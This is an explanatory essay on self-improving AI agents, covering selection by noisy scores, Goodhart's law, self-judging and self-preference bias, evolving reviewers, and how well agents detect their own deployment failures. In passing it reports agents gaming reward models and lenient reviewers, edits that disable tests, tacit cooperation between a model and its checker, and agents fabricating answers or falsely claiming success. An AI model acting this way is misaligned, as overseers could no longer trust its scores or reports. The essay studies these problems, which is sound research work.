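Wang and colleagues started each method from the same agent, which solved 40% of 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and allowed each up to 800 tests. Their own machine reached 56.7%, the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3%, and Robeyns and colleagues' method 50.0% before repeated errors stopped it. The lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine is two tasks out of 60. Their machine also used 517 processor-hours against the Darwin Gödel Machine's 1,231, which is a more convincing advantage, though some of it comes from running edits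 and tests in parallel.

Darzi and colleagues compared clade-based selection with a method that favoured edits whose parents had high scores, using two models and two benchmarks, with twelve runs in each case. On held-out problems, clade-based selection scored between 0.9 and 3.6 points higher in all four comparisons. It also tested at least six times as many children during the search, because the other method used most of its budget on calibration. The result is encouraging for clade metaproductivity but doesn't isolate its effect.

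### What a perfect estimate would achieve

Wang and colleagues prove that a system with exact knowledge of clade metaproductivity could implement a Gödel machine. The theorem holds in a simplified setting:

- Only the score of the final agent counts, and nothing earns a reward along the way.
- An agent's expected result on a task doesn't depend on when it attempts the task or on what happened before.
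- The search for proofs costs nothing, and the machine has full knowledge of how its final agent will be scored.
- The budget is finite and known, and each self-modification uses exactly one unit of it.

In this setting, the Gödel machine always holds a parent agent and its child, and must choose which to continue from. Every later version will descend from the agent it chooses, so the final agent's expected score is the chosen agent's clade metaproductivity. The best decision is therefore to choose the agent with the higher clade metaproductivity.

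This follows almost directly from the definition and is described in the proof as "a simple observation". Any decision would be easy if the average outcome of each option were known, but the theorem doesn't show how closely the pooled rate approximates those averages. It also assumes away the main difficulties of Schmidhuber's original machine, which has a single life in a world that may change and has to spend time on its proofs.

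In the example, it took 400 tests on descendants to find out that B was the better parent. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's prices, those tests would cost about $2,300, not counting the cost of creating the descendants. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) identifies testing as the main bottleneck in such systems and supplements the scores with a language model that compares pairs of edits.

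Clade metaproductivity helps a system decide which agent to develop further, but it can't be used to approve an edit when the edit is made, because it depends on the results of the agent's descendants. More money can't remove that delay. A developer who must decide today whether to deploy a new version has only that version's own results. If the edit did harm that the tests don't measure, every descendant used to judge it may inherit that harm.

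### Picking the highest of many noisy scores

Selection by score has a further problem, which arises even when the test measures exactly the right thing. Suppose that each version's score is its true quality plus a random error:

score = quality + error

We assume that a change's test score is its true quality plus a random error, and that the two are independent and normally distributed with the same variance. Measured in standard deviations of true quality, the scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 100 scores is on average about 2.5 × 1.41, or 3.5, above the mean.

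Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average each accounts for half of any lead. The winner's true quality is only about 1.8 standard deviations above average, and the rest of its lead is luck. For example, if the average version solves 50% of all tasks and the standard deviation of true quality is 4 points, the winner scores about 64% on the test but solves only about 57% of all tasks.

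The selection did find a better version, so it was worth doing, but the score exaggerates how much better. A wider search makes the exaggeration worse. With 1,000 candidates, the best score is about 4.6 above average and the winner's true quality about 2.3. (Versions in a real archive are related to one another, so the exact figures would differ.)

The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent showed a drop of this kind on Polyglot, solving 38.0% of the 50 sampled tasks but only 30.7% of the full benchmark. The original agent scored about the same on both, at 14.0% and 14.2%, so the sample wasn't easier in general. The best agent could have been lucky, or its changes could have suited those 50 tasks.

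A held-out test, on tasks that played no part in the selection, removes the exaggeration. In the example above, the winner's held-out score would average 57%. This corrects the estimate but not the choice, because the same version still wins. Repeated measurement improves the choice itself. If each version's score is the average of several independent measurements, the errors partly cancel:

| Measurements per version | Best of 100 scores | True quality of the winner |
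|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 16 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

The numbers are again standard deviations above average. Perfect measurement would bring both columns to 2.5, so most of the benefit comes from the first few repetitions. Measuring every version four times still takes four times as many tests, so it makes sense to retest only the promising ones. Scores from only a few tests can also be biased. Wang and colleagues saw many agents pass all of their first ten tasks, after which their scores dropped. They explain that when many tasks run in parallel, the easy ones tend to finish first and are overrepresented in early results. After about 50 tests they could barely detect the effect.

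A held-out test stays reliable only while the loop doesn't use its results. If a system checks the held-out score after each edit and keeps the edits that raise it, that score becomes another noisy score to select on. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) therefore runs the held-out test on every saved version only after the run ends. It also scans the starting files for leaked answers.

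### Goodhart's law

Repetition only averages out errors that differ from one measurement to the next. If benchmark scores also depend on something other than quality, such as familiarity with one style of exercise, and versions vary as much in this as in quality, the arithmetic is the same as for random error. The top-scoring version of 100 scores about 3.5 above average, but its quality is only about 1.8 above. Repeating the test, however, gives about 3.5 again, and so does testing on held-out tasks from the same benchmark, because those scores depend on the same irrelevant skill.

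This problem is an instance of Goodhart's law. In the 1970s, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote about monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to break down once a government relies on them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its best-known wording in 1997: a measure that becomes a target is no longer a good measure. In an improvement loop, the score begins as evidence of ability, but the loop keeps any change that raises it, whether through real ability, luck, a narrow skill that suits the test, or an edit that disables the test.

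A different kind of test can reveal some of this. *Mendel Gödel Machine* reports experiments in which the Huxley-Gödel Machine's method raised an agent's score on Polyglot from 50.8% to 77.9%. On SWE-bench Pro, the evolved agent solved 13.3% of tasks, while the original agent solved 16.7%. The small drop may be due to chance, but the 27-point gain clearly did not carry over.

Other gains have carried over well. The best agent that the Darwin Gödel Machine evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot without training on it, nearly matching the 30.7% solved by the agent evolved on Polyglot. The Polyglot agent, however, raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%. When Wang and colleagues ran a longer search on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, their agent gained 8.2 points on those tasks and 5.3 on unseen tasks from a related benchmark. Each gain therefore has to be checked separately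 to see how much of it is real.

Switching benchmarks can't reveal a fault that all of them miss. SWE-bench and Polyglot both check whether code passes automated tests. If an edit leads an agent to write less secure programs and no test covers security, the agent's scores on both could still rise. Zhang, Hu and colleagues warn that a self-modification loop could amplify such a fault over successive generations.

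## Judging progress when no reliable score exists

Selecting versions by score requires a test that separates better versions from worse ones. A computer can test whether a program works, but not whether an essay is convincing or a research paper deserves publication, and people are too slow and expensive to judge every version. The cheapest substitute is to let the system judge its own work.

### When checking is easier than answering

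In 2023, Madaan and colleagues introduced Self-Refine, a method in which a language model writes an answer, criticizes it and then revises it. Results improved by about 20 percentage points on average over seven tasks, but hardly at all in mathematics. Later that year, Huang, Chen and colleagues found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes did worse after trying (*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*).

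A second look helps only if the model is better at recognizing a good answer than at producing one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured this difference. They had a model answer each question 128 times and judge every answer, and they discarded the answers it rejected. The generation-verification gap is then

gap = accuracy of the approved answers − accuracy of all the answers

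Suppose 50 of a model's 100 answers are right, and it approves 40 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones. Of the 60 approved answers, 67% are right, compared with 50% of all its answers, so the gap is 17 points. A model that approves everything has a gap of zero, however good its answers are.

The gap depends heavily on the task. On trivia questions it stayed below one point for every model, including one that answered 41% of them correctly, because checking a fact takes the same knowledge as recalling it. On small sudoku puzzles, where checking a solution is much easier than finding one, filtering raised a 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 9% to 26%. Smaller models gained nothing, because even checking a sudoku takes some reasoning.

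Song and colleagues also repeatedly trained models on answers the models had generated and approved themselves. The gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for small and large models. The answers also became less varied. The models were right more often on the first try, but less likely to find a correct answer at least once in many tries, perhaps because they had rejected correct answers that they rarely gave. Some of the apparent progress came only from two models learning to put their answers where the test expected them.

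When the judge stayed the same and the model it judged got stronger, the gap shrank because the remaining mistakes were harder to spot. These models date from 2023 and 2024, but any self-improving system that keeps its first judge is likely to have the same problem.

### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Many of today's leading models learned to reason by reinforcement learning on problems with known answers. Self-rewarding methods try to do without known answers. In 2024, for example, Yuan and colleagues had a language model score its own answers, then trained it on the ones it scored highest.

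He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, studied a narrower form, which rewards a model for being confident or for giving the answer it gives most often. They show that such training mostly strengthens whatever the model already prefers. If p is the share of attempts that give the most common answer, the reward pushes p towards

p′ = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

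where k is greater than 1 and depends on how strongly the training responds to rewards. Suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time. With k = 2, the wrong answer's share would rise to 75%, then 86%, then 92%. If the right answer had started at 60%, the same training would have made the model more accurate.

When He et al. trained a small model on 25 problems, one at a time, its preferred answer switched between right and wrong in only three cases. In the other 22, training only increased the model's confidence in the answer it already preferred. On a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, rewarding the most common answer at first worked as well as rewarding the correct one, but accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising. Even the most stable settings they found only delayed this collapse to around 1,000 training steps. Other rewards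 based on confidence led to very short answers or repetitive text, both of which are easy ways to raise the model's confidence.

Training on 128 problems or fewer did not cause a collapse. In one run, the model's most common answer was wrong on nearly all 32 training problems, yet its results on other problems improved. He et al. suggest that the training carried over to problems where the model already leaned towards the right answer.

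*Co-rewarding* (2025) reports more success with rewards taken from a reworded version of the same question, or from a separate teacher model updated during training. Training was stable and matched or beat training on correct answers in several settings. He and colleagues did not include this method in their comparison, so it may prevent the collapse or only postpone it. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that majority voting succeeded only for models specialized in mathematics, and that rewarding confidence failed everywhere.

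A model judges its own work more reliably when the answer is easy to check. He et al. had models combine given numbers to reach a target and then judge whether their own solutions worked. The verdicts became less accurate around training step 200, as the model began to exploit its own mistakes as a judge, but they then recovered, and the solutions kept improving. A model already trained to follow instructions went from over 60% to over 80% correct. He et al. class this as an external reward, although the verdict still comes from the model. The method works because a model can reliably check simple arithmetic, whereas it can't reliably judge an essay.

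### A judge's preference for its own output

A model that judges open-ended work may also favour its own style. This bias is hard to measure because a simple comparison can mix it with real differences in quality, as *Who Judges Matters* (2026) points out. A strong model's answers may deserve the high marks it gives them.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) works without a reliable score by comparing how different judges rank the same answer. Every model tested on medical questions ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. The models favoured answers from closely related models about as much as their own. Hiding the names of the models that wrote the answers barely changed the bias, which was slightly smaller when the judges could see them.

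*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that language models judging with a detailed marking scheme still favoured their own output, especially when they recognized it as theirs.

A model's bias toward its own writing can grow in an improvement loop. According to *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), earlier research found that repeated self-refinement made text more fluent and also strengthened the model's preference for it. A rising score from a judge with this bias might mean only that the work has become more like what the judge would write.

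Using a second model to judge progress does not necessarily solve the problem. *Survival is the Only Reward* (2026) argues that a model and its checker tend to start cooperating tacitly, so selection needs a signal that doesn't come from either model's preferences.

### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

A fixed judge is easier to game. *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment* (2025) describes an agent that learned to game its reward model when the researchers stopped retraining that model, and gamed it much less when they resumed. But if the loop can change its own judge, something has to ensure that the new judge is better and doesn't just give higher scores.

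*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović et al., 2026) lets the evaluator change, but only at set times and only if the new version does better on an external anchor. The name comes from the biologist Leigh Van Valen's Red Queen hypothesis that species must keep adapting because their competitors do too.

Each entry in the machine's archive is a workspace of code. For scientific papers, it contains a writer, a reviewer, and a meta-agent that can edit all the code, including its own. The search runs in periods called epochs:

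1. The machine freezes one reviewer, which judges all the writers' papers until the next checkpoint.
2. The search goes on editing workspaces, which produces new writers and new reviewers. It picks workspaces to edit by clade metaproductivity, the pooled success of a version and its descendants.
3. The machine tests the new reviewers on the anchor, a fixed set of 100 papers with known decisions to accept or reject.
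4. At the checkpoint, the reviewer with the best anchor score takes over. The incumbent wins ties.
5. If the reviewer has changed, the machine erases every score that depended on the old one and recalculates the pooled results.

The anchor score is deliberately cautious. It is the 5th percentile of the plausible accuracies given a reviewer's results, so a reviewer can't score highly from a few lucky verdicts. A challenger that judged 9 of 10 papers correctly would score about 0.64, so it wouldn't replace an incumbent that judged 85 of 100 correctly and scored about 0.78.

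Erasing the old reviewer's scores prevents the search from comparing scores from different reviewers. Suppose a lenient reviewer accepted 80% of writer A's papers, and a new, stricter reviewer accepted 50% of writer B's. A looks better, but the new reviewer might accept only 40% of A's papers. The system keeps the papers, so the new reviewer can judge them if the search returns to A. It also keeps results that never depended on the reviewer, such as those from executable tests.

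The machine can replace its reviewer only at checkpoints, and each checkpoint comes after twice as many evaluations as the one before. This limits repeated judging to at most about twice the number of evaluations in the run. If the machine could replace its reviewer after every evaluation, repeated judging could grow with the square of that number.

Iacob and colleagues tested what happens without these steps. With a fixed reviewer, the writer eventually got all 75 of its test papers accepted, so the search had nothing left to improve on. When they replaced reviewers but kept the old scores, the ranking of agents hardly changed, and replacements eventually stopped.

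### What the results are worth

The baseline in the main experiments is a search that uses the Huxley-Gödel Machine's method with fixed evaluators.

| Held-out measure | Baseline | Red Queen Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE programming tasks solved | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Polyglot exercises solved | 69.9% | 71.7% |
| Papers accepted, similar search cost | 21.8% | 38.8% |
| Papers accepted, best writer found | 21.8% | 40.5% |
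| Proof score out of 7, best prover found | 3.73 | 4.33 |

The programming tasks come with tests, so the evolved code reviewer only adds a second opinion there. On DeepSWE, the new agent solved 23 of 28 tasks and the baseline solved 21. The reviewer probably doesn't explain even this small difference. The search produced the winning agent after three replacements, and every reviewer before the last one accepted over 80% of the patches that failed the tests. Iacob and colleagues say these reviewers gave the search almost no signal. Improvements to the code that the programmer and the reviewer share may have helped, since 83% of the accepted code edits changed shared code or both roles. The two extra tasks may instead be luck.

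The gain in paper writing is much larger, but a panel of four AI reviewers decides which papers are accepted. Their acceptance rates for the best writer's papers range from 5% to 86%. One of the reviewers evolved in the same run as the writer. With that reviewer excluded, the average acceptance rate still rises from 25.7% to 43.7%, so most of the relative improvement remains.

All four reviewers and both writers run on the same language model, GPT-5.5, so a general preference for that model's style would help the baseline too. But a longer search is more likely to find preferences these reviewers share, and the best writer used about five times as many search tokens as the baseline writer. The comparison at similar token use is therefore fairer. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that no human expert judged the papers, so the experiment doesn't show that the papers are better science.

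The proof results show that the choice of graders can change which system scores higher. With three AI graders, the best evolved prover averages 4.33 and a hand-designed system averages 4.07. Without the grader that evolved alongside it, the prover averages 4.03 and the hand-designed system 4.08.

### Using old mistakes to train a stricter reviewer

The baseline's reviewer was lenient towards machine-written papers. It accepted 45% of human-written papers, half of which deserved acceptance according to the anchor. It accepted 64% of the baseline writer's papers and 86% of the best evolved writer's.

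To counter this, Iacob and colleagues collected the machine-written papers that a displaced reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. They call this collection an adversarial pool. A reviewer's score becomes

Q = ½ × (good anchor papers accepted) + ¼ × (bad anchor papers rejected) + ¼ × (pool papers rejected)

where each term is a share between 0 and 1. Rejecting everything scores only 0.5. A reviewer that is right about 80% of both kinds of anchor paper and rejects 40% of the pool scores 0.7, and it can gain another 0.1 by rejecting 80% of the pool.

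The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of human-written papers and 29% to 31% of those by the two evolved writers. Its accuracy on human-written papers was 80%, compared with 84% for the reviewer it replaced. Iacob and colleagues conclude that the new reviewer is equally strict with people and machines. This holds only if the papers are equally good, which nobody checked. The pool also rewards a reviewer for rejecting any paper in it, even one that deserved acceptance. And the new reviewer accepted only 10% of the baseline writer's papers, so its acceptance rate for machine-written papers does not generally match its rate for human-written ones.

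### How much a replacement can lose

Anchor results are estimates, so a worse evaluator can sometimes win. Let Q(e) now be evaluator e's true quality on the anchor, which is the score it would get from an exact evaluation, and let η be the largest error in any estimate. Then

Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η

The new evaluator was selected, so its estimated quality is at least as high as the old one's. But its estimate may be up to η too high, and the old evaluator's may be up to η too low, so the replacement can lower true quality by up to 2η, or 0.06 when η = 0.03.

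Whether such losses add up depends on what the machine does with its estimates. Suppose it makes new ones at every checkpoint, and chance works against the incumbent each time:

| Checkpoint | Incumbent's true quality | Its estimate | Challenger's true quality | Its estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.68 |

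Quality falls from 0.80 to 0.65 in three replacements, even though no estimate is off by more than 0.03. If each estimate can be off by up to η, the loss after k replacements could reach 2ηk.

If the machine instead stores each evaluator's estimate and never changes it, the losses can't add up. The first winner keeps its estimate of 0.78, so the next challenger, with an estimate of 0.73, can't replace it. Every later winner must have an estimate at least as high as the original evaluator's 0.77, so its true quality is at least 0.74. The total loss is therefore at most 0.06, however many replacements there are. However, an estimate that is too high by chance also stays, and may keep out a slightly better challenger.

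Another solution is to keep the original evaluator among the candidates. The winner is always within 2η (here 0.06) of the best candidate, so it can never fall further than that below the original, even with new estimates. The Red Queen Gödel Machine keeps its anchor results and adds to them, so its estimates change but usually become more accurate.

An η of 0.03 may be optimistic. For a reviewer that gets 85 of 100 anchor papers right, the cautious score alone is about 0.07 below its actual accuracy. This error can change which candidate wins, because it isn't equal for candidates with different amounts of testing.

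An adversarial pool weakens the guarantee further, because changing the pool changes what the score measures. Each change lowers the bound by a further δ, the largest change that the new pool makes to any evaluator's score. Since the pool counts for a quarter of the score, δ is at most 0.25.

The guarantee also covers only what the anchor measures. If the known decisions are biased, the best evaluator will reproduce the bias, and accuracy on human-written papers may not carry over to machine-written ones. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed anchor limits the evaluator in this way, and suggest adding further objectives and using the anchor only as a guardrail. This would allow more improvement but leave less of the standard under outside control.

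### Searching for novelty

The Red Queen Gödel Machine can also change the tasks while the judge stays the same. In one experiment, agents designed rewards for training a simulated four-legged robot to walk. When the machine added obstacles as the search went on, all five runs produced rewards that could train robots to jump, a task the search had never included. Without the obstacles, three of five did.

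Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley went further and removed the target. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), they evolved controllers for a simulated robot in a maze where the direct route towards the exit led to a dead end. A search that rewarded getting closer to the exit solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs, while one that rewarded only new behaviour solved it in 39.

Their method, novelty search, describes each controller's behaviour by the point where the robot ends up. A controller's novelty is the average distance from that point to the k nearest points that other controllers have reached:

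novelty(x) = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_k) / k

Once many robots have stopped in the dead end, another that stops there scores almost nothing, so the search moves on to other parts of the maze.

People chose the description of behaviour that steers this search. If they had described controllers by how often the robot turned, the search might have produced robots that spin endlessly. People also supplied the test for whether a robot had reached the exit. The maze is small enough that exploring it thoroughly leads to the exit, but a coding agent can produce an unlimited number of different programs, nearly all of them useless. Some later methods therefore keep the best version of each kind of behaviour, which again requires a quality score.

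In 2024, Edward Hughes and colleagues argued that open-endedness, the ability to keep producing new things that an observer can learn from, is essential for superhuman AI. Their definition uses an observer who studies a system's first t products and then tries to predict product number T. The system is open-ended if it satisfies two conditions:

- Novelty: if the observer stops learning at t, later products eventually become harder to predict.
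- Learnability: the more of the earlier products the observer has studied, the better it predicts product T.

A screen of random static is never learnable, because studying it doesn't help predict the next image. A machine that prints the same poem every day soon stops being novel. A scientific field can stay both novel and learnable for a long time, since each discovery is surprising but makes sense given earlier ones.

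The definition can identify continuing development without a fixed goal, but someone has to choose the observer and what it tries to predict. If the observer is a person, the system counts as open-ended only as long as that person can keep up. A system that acts as its own observer may pursue whatever it happens to find learnable. An endless series of increasingly ingenious computer viruses could meet both conditions, so a developer still has to judge separately whether the products are useful or safe.

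### Learning to assess one's own learning

In a 2025 position paper, Tennison Liu and Mihaela van der Schaar argue that truly self-improving agents need intrinsic metacognitive learning, the ability to assess and adapt how they learn. They divide it into knowing one's own abilities and ways of learning, planning what to learn and how, and evaluating whether the learning worked. In their view, most existing agents rely on fixed, human-designed procedures for this.

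For example, a coding agent might detect that practising on database problems no longer improves its results, while reading other agents' solutions still helps. It could then change both what it studies and how. In Koch's terms, it would be revising its control rules, which govern how it improves, but not necessarily its criterion of success. The agent directs this search by estimating how much it will learn from each option.

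To check that estimate, the agent has to compare its results before and after the learning, so it still needs a way to judge them. It can measure its progress on tasks that have tests, but essays would need a judge. If the agent judged its own essays, a bias towards its own style could look like successful learning.

The agent may also misjudge its own abilities. Blandfort and Pawar found almost no correlation between models' predictions of their own behaviour and what they did. Ji and colleagues describe self-correction as still fragile and often dependent on outside support such as verifiers. Liu and van der Schaar leave open how people and agents should divide the work of assessment. People could let the agent choose what to practise and check its claims of progress using a set of tasks it never sees.

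## Noticing failures without outside help

Tests, judges and hidden tasks all assess a version before anyone relies on it. Once the version is in use, nobody scores its work, and the world may stop resembling the tests. If the version then starts to fail, the system can repair it only after noticing the failure.

An improvement loop that selects by score does little to develop an agent's ability to notice its own failures. During development the agent sees every failure, because the loop runs the tests and returns the results. A version that could detect its own failures once in use would score no higher than one that couldn't, so the loop doesn't select for this ability.

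*Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) measured how well agents notice failures when someone asks them to write the necessary checks.

### Measuring detection and repair on the same failures

Each agent in the experiment writes a program that carries out a task without calling a language model at every step. The agent improves its program in the usual loop and keeps a new version only if the task score improves. The agent itself doesn't change, so this is self-modification only if the agent and its program count as one system.

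The study uses five tasks. Three are games. Seaquest is an arcade game in which a submarine rescues divers, Kangaroo is another arcade game, and Craftax is a survival game. In service autoscaling, the program adds and removes servers for a simulated online service. In AppWorld, it compiles a daily report from simulated music, payment and email apps. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-6.1 Sol, wrote the programs behind the main results, and parts of the study were repeated with six other models.

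In some program formats, the instructions require the agent to write down what each rule relies on and to add a runtime check for it. At every step, a check returns "confirmed", "contradicted" or no verdict. It raises an alarm once it has been contradicted at least three times and more often than confirmed, so a check with five contradictions and eight confirmations stays silent. (In AppWorld, one contradiction is enough.)

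The researchers then froze the programs and changed their environments. One change made new servers take fifteen minutes to start instead of three, and another swapped senders and receivers in the payment app. Separate Codex sessions, which were shown neither the programs nor their results, wrote all but nine of the changes. The researchers kept only changes that left the task possible.

Let J⁰ be a program's mean score in the original environment and J⁻ its mean score over ten episodes in the changed one. The program has failed if

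J⁻ < ½ J⁰

A Seaquest program that normally completes 3.6 rescues per episode fails if it averages fewer than 1.8, half its usual number. A detector misses a failure if it raises an alarm in fewer than half of the ten episodes.

Finally, the researchers called the agent back to repair the failures, including those that had raised no alarm, without telling it what had changed. A repair succeeded if the revised program got back to at least half of its original score. This let them count the failures the agent could have fixed if it had been called.

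### What the checks missed

Cao and colleagues compared the programs' own checks with two outside detectors, which both had records of 20 normal runs of each program. One, the outcome rule, raises an alarm when a program's successes in an episode fall below half its normal average. The other, the general monitor, learns the usual range of many statistics, such as how often each kind of object appears, and raises an alarm when a run falls outside those ranges. The table gives the share of failures that each detector missed for the Codex programs with checks.

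| Task | Failures | Own checks | Outcome rule | General monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 168 | 52% | 7% | 5% |
| Kangaroo | 22 | 55% | 9% | 18% |
| Service autoscaling | 25 | 64% | 8% | 0% |
| AppWorld | 28 | 89% | not available | 61% |
| Craftax | 8 | 0% | 25% | 0% |

The outcome rule's figures are low partly because the rule and the definition of failure both use a halving of success as their criterion. But the rule is a single line of code, and the agents could have approximated it in their own checks. It can't be used in AppWorld because a program there can't observe whether its report is correct.

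The general monitor reacts to any kind of change. In the first three tasks, it raised an alarm in 52% to 69% of the cases where a program kept working despite a change, compared with at most 11% for the outcome rule. In Craftax, it raised an alarm on 68% of days when nothing had changed, which makes it useless there. The programs' own checks caught all eight Craftax failures, a small sample, but also raised false alarms in 32% of the cases where the program kept working.

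The Seaquest checks would still work poorly with a more sensitive alarm. If a single contradiction triggered it, they would miss only 11% of failures but raise an alarm in 79% of normal episodes, because normal play also contradicts the checks.

The exact miss rates are uncertain because a few changes caused most of the failures. In Seaquest, 5 of the 25 changes account for 187 of the 295 failures across all programs, including those without checks. Resampling both programs and changes gave a plausible range of 32% to 71% for the 52% miss rate, and 13% to 91% for Kangaroo's. AppWorld's range was the only one entirely above 50%.

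The AppWorld result has a different weakness, which is that the researchers chose their definition of failure after seeing the results of two others. The first produced no failures, and the second produced 18, fewer than the 20 they had required in advance. Under the third, a day fails unless the whole report is correct. They then registered this definition, had Codex write 16 new programs, and found that the checks missed 95% of 112 failures. This makes it unlikely that the original 89% came from choosing a convenient definition.

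### Failures the agent could have fixed

When called, Codex repaired most of the failures that had raised no alarm: 69 of 77 in Seaquest, all 37 in service autoscaling and all 55 in AppWorld. These counts include programs written without checks. Under the changes, the Seaquest programs kept 5% of their original performance before the repair sessions and 81% after. Codex's repairs were equally good whether it received a detailed report, a bare alert or no information.

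Codex could also recognize the failures afterwards. Given unlabelled recordings from Seaquest, it identified a change in all 120 episodes from failing programs and in none of the 80 normal ones. The records contained the information needed to detect the failures, but the checks that ran during the episodes didn't use it.

In service autoscaling, most repairs by Mistral-Medium-3.5 and gemma-4-31B failed, so an alarm to help them detect failures would have made little difference.

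To measure how much success a program loses when nothing signals a failure, Cao and colleagues replayed ten-day deployments in which the environment changed before day four. The figures are total success as a share of what the program would have achieved without the change.

| What calls the agent | Seaquest | Service autoscaling |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| The program's own checks | 0.46 | 0.56 |
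| The general monitor | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| A call on the day of the change | 0.86 | 0.83 |

Replacing Codex with a perfect repairer while keeping the programs' own checks would add only 0.01 and 0.03. Part of the Seaquest loss occurs because the replay allows only one repair session, and a false alarm before the change uses it up. If such alarms didn't use up the session, the programs' own checks would reach 0.60, still well below the general monitor.

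### Correct checks that look in the wrong place

One Seaquest program had a check that touching a diver adds one to the number of divers on board. After one of the changes, divers swam away whenever the submarine came near, and rescues fell from 3.6 per episode to zero. The program raised no alarm in any of the ten episodes. The check was correct, but it could return a verdict only when the submarine touched a diver, which never happened after the change.

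To test whether such gaps explain the misses in general, Cao and colleagues left the programs unchanged and added statistics for the checks to examine, each computed from one recorded variable. In Seaquest, adding statistics known to respond to the change cut the share of failures missed from 52% to 4%, while adding the same number of unrelated statistics cut it only to 50%. Randomly chosen statistics also worked if there were enough of them. With 8, the checks missed 25% of the failures, and with 32 they missed 4%.

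A general result explains why coverage matters so much. Let P₀ be the probability distribution of everything a monitor sees while a program works normally, and P₁ the distribution while it fails. Then

detection rate ≤ false alarm rate + TV(P₁, P₀)

The total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of a monitor's observations in normal and failed runs is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Raising an alarm is one such event, so its probability can't differ by more than TV. If TV is 0.1 and the monitor raises false alarms in 3% of normal runs, it can detect at most 13% of failures. No alarm rule can exceed this limit without new information.

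Sometimes the missing information is how often a check applies. In the diver example, there were no contradictions, but there were also no confirmations, which was abnormal. The researchers learned the normal range of each check's contradictions from 20 ordinary episodes and raised an alarm when contradictions fell outside that range. This still missed 61% of Seaquest failures. Adding the normal range of confirmations reduced the share missed to 15%, with false alarms in about 4% of normal episodes. The researchers chose these settings on the same data, which makes the result look better than it is. With the settings fixed, the rule missed 11% to 20% of failures in other sets of Codex programs, but 48% for the six other models.

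### Telling the agent what its checks are for

The standard Seaquest instructions did not mention that anyone would deploy the program. Cao and colleagues added a paragraph for new Codex sessions explaining that the game might change in unforeseen ways and that only a broken check could call the agent back.

The share of missed failures fell from 69% to 6%. All 16 new programs checked that rescues kept happening within a time limit, which none of the 16 programs written under the standard instructions did. Without these progress checks, the new programs would have missed 70% of failures. But false alarms rose from 6% to 10% of normal episodes.

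In AppWorld, where a program has no visible outcome to watch, the misses still fell from 95% to 0%. Codex wrote checks that compared independent ways of getting the same information, such as requesting a filtered list from an app and filtering the full list within the program. The new programs were about three times as long and got the report right on 96% of normal days, down from 100%.

Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, show why such comparisons work. They found that 11 of 15 public research services sometimes ignore part of a request and return a plausible wrong answer with no error. Nothing in the answer itself reveals the fault, but extra queries can. Suppose a catalogue has 120 human tissue samples, 70 of them from women. The count for women plus the count for everyone else should be 70 + 50 = 120.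 If the service ignores the filter for sex, both counts come back as 120, and 120 + 120 is not 120. (Noticing isn't enough, however: when a judge with access to such queries flagged a count, agents still reported it 77.4% of the time.)

The added paragraph did not help every model. In AppWorld, three open models still missed 84%, 87% and 100% of their failures. Without the paragraph, one of them, Mistral-Medium-3.5, had missed only 51%, but half of its programs raised an alarm every day.

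Besides stating a purpose, the paragraph told the agent to write checks that break whenever the program can no longer achieve its mission, "whatever the reason", which is close to asking for a progress check. Codex still had to work out how to build one, especially in AppWorld, but people supplied the idea of what to watch for.

Asking Codex to write monitors that recorded every kind of object and the range of every number backfired. These monitors caught every failure but also raised an alarm in 99.8% of normal episodes. Letting Codex test its checks against five sample changes didn't help either, and the resulting programs missed 17% of failures under new changes.

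Cao and colleagues were surprised that the paragraph succeeded, because they had predicted that most of the gap would remain. Of the 120 predictions they registered in advance, 69 held, 36 failed, 14 were undetermined and one held for only four of five models. So many failures cast doubt on how well they can predict what agents will do, but because they listed every prediction, it is harder to suspect them of reporting only convenient results.

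The result also suggests that rewarding only scores may not fully explain why the loop neglects checks, since Codex wrote much better checks under the same selection method. In service autoscaling, the miss rate fell from 95% to 79% to 64% over three generations, although the loop did not select for this. The researchers did not test a loop that rewards detection. Such a loop might produce good checks, or checks that work only on the failures used to select them.

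### Failures in everyday use

Agents that call a model at every step can miss failures too. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that 6% to 26% of runs with faulty tools ended in a confident invented answer, because the agent accepted bad data when it first arrived. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that on AppWorld, 75.8% of failures by agents that explicitly signal completion involved a false claim of success. Language models acting as judges tended to accept such claims.

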